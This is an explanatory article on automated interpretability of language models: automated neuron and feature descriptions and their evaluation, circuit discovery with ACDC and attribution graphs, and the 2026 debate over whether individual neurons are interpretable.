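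The low scores are probably due in part to the neurons themselves, since no short description fits a neuron that responds to both cat faces and cars. The researchers therefore searched for directions that were easier to describe, by alternately describing a direction and adjusting it to fit the description better. In layer 10, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons. Because the search selected directions for being easy to describe, their scores don't show that the model uses them.

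OpenAI's descriptions also covered only the text that activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the rest of the model. The description "fires on full stops" would be correct for a neuron that makes the next word start with a capital letter and for one that helps count sentences, so readers couldn't use it to tell the two apart.

### Cheaper tests and harder ones

The cost of descriptions soon fell. The research group EleutherAI estimated that its method could describe 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the same price per feature, 30 million descriptions would cost $26,000 with Llama. The main obstacle is therefore finding out which descriptions are wrong, rather than paying for them.

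In a detection test, which is easier than OpenAI's simulation, a language model is given a feature's description and a mixture of texts, and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature. It makes one yes-or-no judgement per text instead of predicting a number for every token, which saves money but ignores how strongly the feature fires. Heap and his colleagues used a similar test when they found that features from random networks could score as well as features from trained ones.

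Another approach is to generate new inputs. In Summarize and Score, a method Atkinson and Feucht describe, a language model writes texts that fit the description, and researchers check whether these activate the neuron or feature more than unrelated texts do. The method recovered 88% of the correct descriptions when researchers tested it on artificial text detectors whose descriptions they already knew. This fell to about 67% when they restricted the reference texts or added a lot of noise. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that even this figure may be too high, because the reference texts came from the same collection as the correct descriptions.

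The two tests catch opposite mistakes. If the French-cities neuron is labeled "names of cities", a model given that label will write sentences about Rome and Lima, the neuron won't fire, and the error will be obvious. But if a neuron responds to all cities and is labeled "French cities", every generated text about Paris or Lyon will activate it, and the label will pass. Finding what the label leaves out requires looking at other texts that activate the neuron, as a detection test does.

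*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested OpenAI's descriptions more strictly, in two ways. The observational test checked whether a neuron fired on all texts that referred to the concept in its description and on no others. The second test intervened on the neuron to see whether it carried that concept through the model. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates and little causal effect.

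### Why the strongest examples mislead

Most automated descriptions start from the texts that activate a feature most strongly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how badly this can mislead, using the example of neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. In a collection of questions from Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they were about people taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have found a convincing label for the neuron, but the label would have depended on which collection they used.

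To see how common this was, the researchers sorted 624,712 sentences from four collections by how strongly they activated a neuron. Two people then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were the strongest examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences. Both also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which there is no reason to think the model uses, so finding a pattern is not good evidence that a neuron means something. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

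Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be close together and resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the farthest sentences in one have little in common with the farthest in another. Some directions did track a property more generally, but ten strong examples from a single collection were not enough to show which ones.

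Bolukbasi and colleagues, however, used "neuron" to mean a single number in the vector that represents a whole sentence, not a hidden unit in an MLP. The arithmetic of directions suggests there was little reason to expect one such number to have a clear meaning. An SAE feature is more likely to have one. Still, the result for random directions applies to any method that looks only at the top examples, and the researchers' advice to test a label on several collections of text is easy to follow.

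### Agents that test their own labels

Language models can now test a label by making up new examples and trying them, as a person who doubted it would. MAIA, an early system of this kind for image models, used GPT-4V to generate or edit pictures, look at how a neuron responded, and choose the next experiment. On synthetic neurons whose correct descriptions were known, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by people.

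In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 in several roles to explain features in language models. The system starts from the ten texts that activate a feature most and proposes four explanations. For each, it writes a test sentence that should activate the feature, runs the sentence through the model being studied, and then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. It can keep more than one explanation if the feature has several meanings.

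One feature in the model Qwen3-4b was labelled "English negative contractions" on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. SAGE found that "won't" and "don't" didn't activate it at all, but the end of "can't" did. Another label mentioned synchronisation between parts of a program, especially "lock" commands. SAGE confirmed this in three programming languages and found that a sentence about locking a door had no effect. OpenAI's researchers noticed in 2023 that their descriptions were often too broad, and this kind of test is well suited to finding out by how much.

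Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on 120 features in three models. New text that a model wrote from SAGE's descriptions was much more likely to activate the feature. In the deepest layer tested in GPT-OSS-20b, the success rate rose from 0.12 to 0.67, though in Qwen3-4b it only reached 0.28. The accuracy of predictions on existing text improved much less, from a range of 0.52–0.70 to 0.65–0.83, and in one layer it didn't improve at all. This difference is unsurprising because SAGE refines its descriptions by writing text and checking whether the feature fires, which is almost exactly what the first measure tests.

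More recent systems automate more of the workflow. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a person still supplies the question, but a coordinating agent calls one program to extract SAE features and find those that indicate a chosen category of text, and another to explain them.

### Searching for circuits by ablation

A good description of every feature would still not explain how the features work together. Wang and colleagues searched for the indirect-object circuit by hand, and in 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated this kind of search with a program called ACDC, for Automatic Circuit Discovery. ACDC starts at the output and goes through the connections between components, replacing the information that passes through each one with information from a different prompt. If the output hardly changes, ACDC deletes the connection, and the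 connections left at the end form the circuit.

Every test requires another run of the model. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, but they form more than 11,000 pairs in which one component can feed another. Later methods use gradients to estimate all the effects from a few runs, which is faster but less exact. Many also treat a circuit as the same at every token, although a head may matter at one word and do nothing useful at the next. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*.

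*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) follows the ACDC paper in judging a circuit by whether it represents the algorithm that the network uses and whether it contains anything irrelevant. It tests the first by measuring how well the circuit performs the task and the second by counting the circuit's connections. Both measurements are easy to automate, but the indirect-object circuit had already shown that good performance does not establish that a circuit represents the network's algorithm. Redundancy is a particular problem for a search that deletes parts one by one, because the search can delete one of two interchangeable heads and report only half of the mechanism.

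ACDC also doesn't explain what the parts it keeps do. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what each component of a known circuit does. For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments, studied the results and tried again. It could look at what a head attended to, copy activations from one prompt into another, and write its own prompts. Across six circuits from published research, it made 6,382 requests for experiments, about 14 per component.

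Claude's explanations often matched those of the human researchers, though not perfectly. But it did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and answered once, without running experiments. Claude had also memorised the paper on the indirect-object circuit. When the researchers asked about that circuit without providing any data, it listed the heads by layer and number, along with their roles.

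Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Claude's performance fell substantially when the researchers replaced more than 70% of each experimental result with scrambled data. It barely fell when they replaced less, perhaps because Claude relied on memory or because it could still interpret the noisy results. The human answers were not always reliable. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

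Haklay and colleagues therefore suggest a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model. A standard score, from −1 to 1, measures how well this test supports a grouping of heads. For the indirect-object circuit, it averaged −0.28 for random groups, 0.03 for the agent's and 0.21 for the experts'. The agent's average was also below the experts' score in the other four circuits tested this way. The swap test is a better basis for comparison than agreement with a paper the agent may have read, but it checks only which heads belong together, not whether the description of their job is right.

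### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLPs are large components with many functions, so a circuit made of them leaves much unexplained. In March 2025, Anthropic published a way to trace circuits through features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to compute an attribution graph for one prompt and one output token. The graph estimates how the active features influence each other and that token.

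They first build a replacement model. An SAE rewrites the activations at one point, but it doesn't show how an MLP turned its input into its output. A transcoder does the MLP's job instead, by taking the same input and predicting the output through a small number of active features. Anthropic used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

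*a*(*k*) = JumpReLU(*E*(*k*) *x*(*k*))

*ŷ*(*l*) = Σ *D*(*k*→*l*) *a*(*k*), summed over layers *k* = 1 to *l*

Here *x*(*k*) is the residual stream at layer *k*, *a*(*k*) holds the activations of that layer's features, and *ŷ*(*l*) is the predicted output of the MLP at layer *l*. Training adjusts *E* and *D* to make the predictions accurate while keeping few features active. In one comparison, the cross-layer design shortened the average input-to-output path from 3.7 steps to 2.3, partly by merging repeated steps. If the original model strengthens "Copenhagen" a little at each of seven layers, the graph may show a single step. This makes the graph easier to read but doesn't match how the model computes the result.

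On its own, the replacement model is a mediocre copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts, excluding easy ones. The researchers therefore correct it for each prompt by adding back the difference between each real MLP output and the predicted one as an error term. They also record the attention patterns and hold them fixed, along with the rescaling steps.

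The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. The outputs would match even if the features were useless, because the error terms would supply everything the features failed to reproduce.

The corrections do make the influences easy to calculate. Each feature's input before its threshold is now a plain sum, in which a source *s* contributes its activation times a weight to a target *t*:

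*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

In an invented example, a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.6 to a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 2.4. A "state" feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6, and an error term, which nobody can interpret, contributes 0.5. The total is 3.5, of which 69% comes from "Dallas", 17% from "state" and 14% from the error term.

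Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections. To find the important ones, a program converts each feature's inputs into shares, as above, and multiplies the shares along every path to the output. If "Texas" supplied half the input to a feature that promotes the answer "Austin", the influence of "Dallas" along that path would be 0.69 × 0.5, or about 0.34. With *A* now standing for the table of all direct shares, the total influence over paths of any length is

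*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

The program then discards features and connections with little influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and error terms and one connection in 500, and the graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The remaining graph can still contain hundreds of features. In one example, cutting it from 236 nodes to 27 reduced a measure of its completeness from 0.87 to 0.58.

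People do most of the remaining steps by hand. They read the texts that activate each feature, label it, and group features with similar roles. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They also tried to automate the grouping, but no method they tried was good enough.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the connection between the two cities, or it could have identified Texas first. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. The "Texas" features and this group both activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so it contains both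 the two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

The graph describes the replacement model, so its steps are only hypotheses about Claude until someone tests them on Claude itself. Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features before running these tests. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

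In the best test, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, since the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't American states, but some required activating the new features more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into this circuit.

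Some results from these tests are more informative than others. The standard intervention holds part of the model fixed up to a chosen layer, and features before that layer respond as the graph predicts simply because of the test's design. Lindsey and colleagues also tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They therefore give the most weight to changes in Claude's output, such as the answer "Sacramento".

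A broader check gave mixed results. Across many pairs of features, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. The replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer after a disturbance, but their responses diverged considerably over later layers. A graph may therefore be right about the main steps but wrong about many details.

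### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a rhyming poem, ending "had to grab it", and Claude wrote a second line ending "a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. This surprised the researchers, who had expected Claude to write one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

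When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect on the final word. The "rabbit" features also influenced the earlier word "like", which helped set up the comparison with a rabbit.

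In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the chosen word 70% of the time. This is strong evidence that Claude can use a planned word to shape a line. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the rest, either Claude didn't plan ahead or the transcoder had no features for the planned words.

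The case is also a good reason to use a method that doesn't begin with a guess. A probe for the word "rabbit" at the line break might have found the plan, but someone would first have had to think to look there.

### Where the graphs fall short

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even these cover only a small part of what happened in the model.

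The fixed attention patterns are a serious limitation. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph connects the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Researchers had already explained this with induction heads in 2021, so the newer method misses something the older one could find. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that Claude copied the letter "B" from the correct option but not how it identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

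The method can also fail on unusual prompts. When someone disguised a request for malware with strange spelling and capital letters, Claude refused, but the graph at those words was almost entirely error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal. This is a problem for safety work, where disguised requests are among the cases people most want to understand.

Feature labels can be unreliable even when people write them. Researchers studying how Claude adds 36 and 59 found that it uses one route to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out the last digit. Because the task was arithmetic, they could check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text examples. For instance, they had taken a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending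 in 5. Nobody can list every case of deception or refusal, so similar mistakes in labeling those features would be much harder to notice.

A trained researcher can often spot the key steps in a graph in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, before any follow-up tests. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the effort at a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words. Each graph covers one output token, so at an hour each, reading the graphs for a 1,000-token answer would take half a working year.

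A graph also doesn't show what the model will do on the next prompt, because its error terms, attention patterns and active features are specific to the prompt that produced it. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs, meaning that each shows a mechanism operating at least once. Finding the same mechanism elsewhere is difficult because dictionaries split features finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

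They also looked at the weights between features, which do stay the same across prompts. This worked fairly well for addition. Elsewhere, many of the largest weights connected features that are never active together, so those connections had no effect on the model's behavior. Filtering out such pairs helps, but can also remove connections through which one feature keeps another inactive.

Other groups can now try the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for computing the graphs on open models, and Neuronpedia published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. Some groups are also trying to automate the interpretation of these graphs. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a way to work out the roles of features in a graph by comparing how they respond to related prompts. The project grew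 out of several days of annotating activations by hand.

Computers now do most of the calculation, while people still make many of the decisions about what the results mean:

| Step | What software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Agents can propose follow-up experiments | Choose the behaviour, the prompts and what counts as success |
| Finding features | SAEs and transcoders learn millions | Choose the layers, dictionary size and penalty |
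| Describing features | Language models write labels at less than a cent each | Correct the labels that matter, especially for abstract features |
| Testing descriptions | Models predict activations and write new test texts | Choose texts that could prove a label wrong, and judge how much error is acceptable |
| Finding the parts of a circuit | ACDC and faster methods delete unneeded connections | Define the task and check for redundant parts |
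| Explaining those parts | Agents propose and test roles, with uneven results | Check the evidence and rule out memorised answers |
| Computing an attribution graph | Software calculates and prunes the connections | Set the thresholds and notice when error terms hide the answer |
| Reading the graph | Early tools compare responses to related prompts | Label features, group them and identify the main steps |
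| Testing the graph | Software changes features and reruns the model | Choose the interventions and decide whether the results support the explanation |
| Generalising to other prompts | Software can calculate weights between features that apply to every prompt | Decide whether two prompts really involve the same mechanism |

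## The dispute over whether neurons are the right unit

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders or transcoders study a second network, because a model's own neurons seemed to have too many meanings. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped find some of the original evidence for this view, argued that it was mistaken. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" a working hypothesis. Its practical conclusion is that researchers can study neurons and their connections directly, without untangling them first.

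Cammarata argues against superposition and thinks neurons group features for reasons that people can discover. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons packs unrelated features into the same neurons. The groupings would then be nearly arbitrary, because many others would have worked as well, and knowing one feature a neuron responds to would give no clue to the others.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

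Olah and colleagues, including Cammarata, had found nothing in common between the cat faces and car fronts that excite the same neuron. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* describes how Cammarata's team tried again. They made feature visualisation follow the way real photographs activate the neuron. This removed stray whiskers and fur, which the older method tended to add because the training set has so many pictures of animals. After also looking at what suppresses the neuron, they concluded that it detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

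The fireboat is the best evidence that the neuron responds to a V shape, because a jet of water has no whiskers or bonnet. But many photographs contain something that could be called a V. Olah and colleagues tested curve detectors with plain drawings and rotated photographs. Running the same tests on this neuron would show how much of its response the V shape explains.

The other classic case was the car feature that seemed to spread over several dog neurons in the next layer. For this to be superposition, later neurons would have to recover the car feature from that combination. Cammarata writes that none do, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. According to Leiphone, the "dog" neurons really detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. These include cars seen from the front, and the signal continues to circuits for both cars and dogs.

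These corrections remove two famous examples, both from one old image classifier, but they don't show that superposition is absent elsewhere. Even in that classifier, Gorton's sparse autoencoder found curve detectors that did not show up in individual neurons, which weakens the claim that studying individual neurons is enough.

### Rebuilding InceptionV1

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, which was a bigger problem than any single neuron. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. He retrained the network with ordinary improvements that came later, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron covered many kinds of car in the small networks, while the large ones had separate neurons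 for specific cars.

DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) identifies the improved network as a ConvNeXt, a later design with residual connections, which let information bypass a layer. Without them, each layer has to carry forward everything later layers will need. The result is good evidence that architecture affects how readable neurons are. It is weaker evidence about the original network, whose deep layers are still messy when Cammarata retrains it.

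*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* provides contrary evidence from AlexNet, an even older image model. In AlexNet, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave more complete and understandable explanations than neurons did. AlexNet has no residual connections either, so Cammarata could explain this result the same way.

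Cammarata also tried to force superposition to appear. He cut layer 3b of InceptionV1, which contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. If a shortage of neurons makes a network pack unrelated features into the same neuron, this cut should have caused it. But Leiphone reports that all ten neurons were interpretable and each covered a broader range of related features. One neuron for curves and loops replaced the ten curve detectors, and two others handled circles.

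The experiment is a weaker test of superposition than it looks, because in the toy models superposition appears only when features are rare, and curves are common. Neuron 379 alone fires in about 11% of cases. A network might merge its curve detectors and still represent rarer features in superposition. Squeezing a late layer, where features are more specific, would be a stronger test, and the small versions of the rebuilt network partly provide one.

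### Neurons that branch

Cammarata explains why so many neurons seem to mix unrelated things with "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training as a branch grows twigs. In his example, a neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to the word "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might find no connection. Leiphone illustrates the idea with a longer chain, from rapeseed flowers to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli.

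Almost any two things can be connected through enough intermediate steps, so a plausible story constructed after the fact is weak evidence. But researchers can check the order by saving copies of a network during training and seeing when each offshoot appears. Cammarata says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

The explanation matters less to someone who wants to use a neuron as an alarm. A detector for "iy" that also fires on "do it yourself" raises the same false alarm whether or not the extra response developed for a sensible reason.

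### Ninety per cent of poles

Cammarata's best-known figure counts "poles" rather than neurons. The simple neuron described earlier never has a negative activation, but many current language models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums:

*a* = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*), where SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + *e*^−*z*)

The first part acts as a gate. If *g* · *x* is 3, the gate gives 2.86, and a second sum of 2 or −2 produces an activation of about 5.7 or −5.7. If *g* · *x* is −6, the gate gives almost zero, so the activation is close to zero for either second sum. The neuron then adds its activation, *a*, times a fixed vector, *w*, to the residual stream, which means a negative activation subtracts a multiple of *w*. The two signs are the neuron's poles, and they can serve different functions.

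In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often alongside smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, the OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. DeepTech rightly warns against comparing the two figures, because the models, tools and standards all changed.

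Counting poles also gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. A neuron that responded to cats when positive and to tax law when negative would count as two clean poles. This is defensible, because later layers can use the sign to separate the two. But if 90% of poles were clean and the poles of each neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have both poles clean.

A long note to the essay explains how much the estimate depends on thresholds. Counting weak activations brings in more related things. A neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, and one for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats. The auditing tool also mistakenly listed some of the *Titanic* neuron's firings as unrelated jobs, because it looked only at earlier text when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata examined small samples more closely,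 counting only strong activations, and found that about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score is very important, but kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

Some readers were very enthusiastic about the essay, but other researchers were much less so. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

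### Testing the neurons of one large model

Potts's complaint was fair in October, before Goodfire published measurements in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many expert sub-networks.

The researchers first tested how many neurons the model needs at once. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token contain 4,096 neurons. When they kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, a rise to 2.058 would lower the typical probability of the correct next token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

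However, an average over ordinary text can hide serious damage to a rare skill. A neuron can also fire rarely without having a single meaning. If it responded to five unrelated things, each present on 0.1% of tokens, it would fire on about 0.5% of tokens and look sparse. Superposition works best when features are this rare, so the result doesn't count against it.

To study what neurons mean, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each firing and which later ones use it. They then grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping firings this way improves on comparing example texts, because texts that seem unrelated to a reader may still involve the same connections. The researchers accept that some neurons really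 are polysemantic.

Next, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the comparison passages were random text. Random text makes the test easy. For the hypothetical neuron that fires on French cities, the overly broad label "names of cities" would do almost as well as the right one, since few random passages mention a non-French city such as Rome.

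An experiment in Cammarata's essay used harder comparisons. DeepTech reports that agents used the descriptions of 200 random neurons to write new texts that should activate them and texts of similar meaning that should not. Among the descriptions that could be properly assessed, 76% of the texts in the first group activated the neuron strongly, and 11% of those in the second group activated it too. These are good results, but they show much more error than the 95% figure suggests.

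The most demanding test was simulation, which resembles the stricter score that OpenAI had found too expensive to use widely. The researchers ablated a neuron, replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The predicted activations repaired 73% of the damage that a perfect replacement would have repaired. For example, if removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and a perfect replacement would recover 0.008 of this, a score of 73% means recovering about 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage.

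That is impressive for a short description, but it applies to one neuron at a time. Explaining a whole model would require something like simulating thousands of neurons together, and errors that are harmless in one neuron could then add up.

The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions capture what activates the neurons most, but a description that left out a neuron's second meaning would still pass this test.

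Much of this evidence is about strong firings. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that stronger firings are easier to describe. If so, ignoring the activations in between is reasonable for explaining typical behaviour, but riskier for a safety check, where the signal could be faint.

### Circuits made of neurons

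The research lab Transluce had made a related case in November 2025. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, suspected that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage. Many had used the numbers in an MLP's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. A single number in that vector, like a single number in the residual stream, needn't mean anything. When the researchers used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits they found were about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders.

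Their main test was whether Llama 3.1 8B matches a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are" or "The parent is". They measured the difference, *m*, between the scores for the right and wrong verb forms, and replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

Here "nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. The researchers also removed the circuit and kept the rest, which should score 0. This second test helps reveal backups like those that complicated the indirect-object circuit. About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures.

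They then repeated Anthropic's Dallas example. Their program found 257 important neurons, from which they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups that matched the ones in Anthropic's attribution graph, even though the model and method were different. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Only suppressing the "state" group failed to change the top answer. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

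Neurons are parts of the original model, so using them avoids the error terms that come from a dictionary's imperfect reconstruction. But their labels are less tidy. One neuron in the "Austin" group is described in terms of words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. The 23 neurons also leave out 234 others that the program identified as important. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

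### Larger models need more neurons

Goodfire's figures for sparsity came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than fixing the number of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

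| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The study also found that Goodfire had not counted the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token. Goodfire had left these neurons switched on, so including them raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12%, still a small share, were enough to stay within the 2.9% limit.

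A neuron in a mixture-of-experts model may also look selective because the router, which decides which experts receive each token, has already sorted the tokens that reach it. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. This result may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

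The figures of 200 neurons for verb agreement and 286,000 neurons per token are compatible. Two hundred neurons can decide between "is" and "are", while the larger figure covers everything the model needs to predict ordinary text. The larger figure matters more to someone who wants to read a whole model. At that rate, a reply of 1,000 tokens involves 286 million neuron activations. But each of those neurons could still have a clear meaning, so the title *LLMs are not already clean* claims more than the evidence shows. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim.

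### What counts as one thing

Part of the dispute is over what counts as polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it does one thing if judged by its output, because it adds the token "John" in both cases. The automated description, which is based on when the neuron fires, doesn't mention John.

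Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic (Shone through its fellowship programme), found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata only if a neuron's concepts should be counted by its output. The John neuron would be useful for making a model say "John" but poor at detecting hacking. Their practical results fit this pattern. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. Neurons also detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

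Goodfire's modes use another standard, based on connections. Someone also has to decide whether the same idiom in two languages is one thing or two. Cammarata thinks little depends on such choices and that the reason things share a neuron matters much more. He is right that no threshold will settle the argument about superposition. But the choice does affect the 90% figure, because a stricter definition could reclassify many of those neurons as having several functions.

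*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, the observation that neurons respond to unrelated things, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. People often treat the two as the same. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). These directions are at right angles, so there is no superposition, yet both neurons respond to both features.

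Superposition could also exist outside the neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, which all write into a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Their output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, even if every neuron has a single clear function. Attention heads also write into this stream. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects interpretability to need more than one tool. He considers MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already, but would use different methods for attention and the residual stream.

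### Results that could decide it

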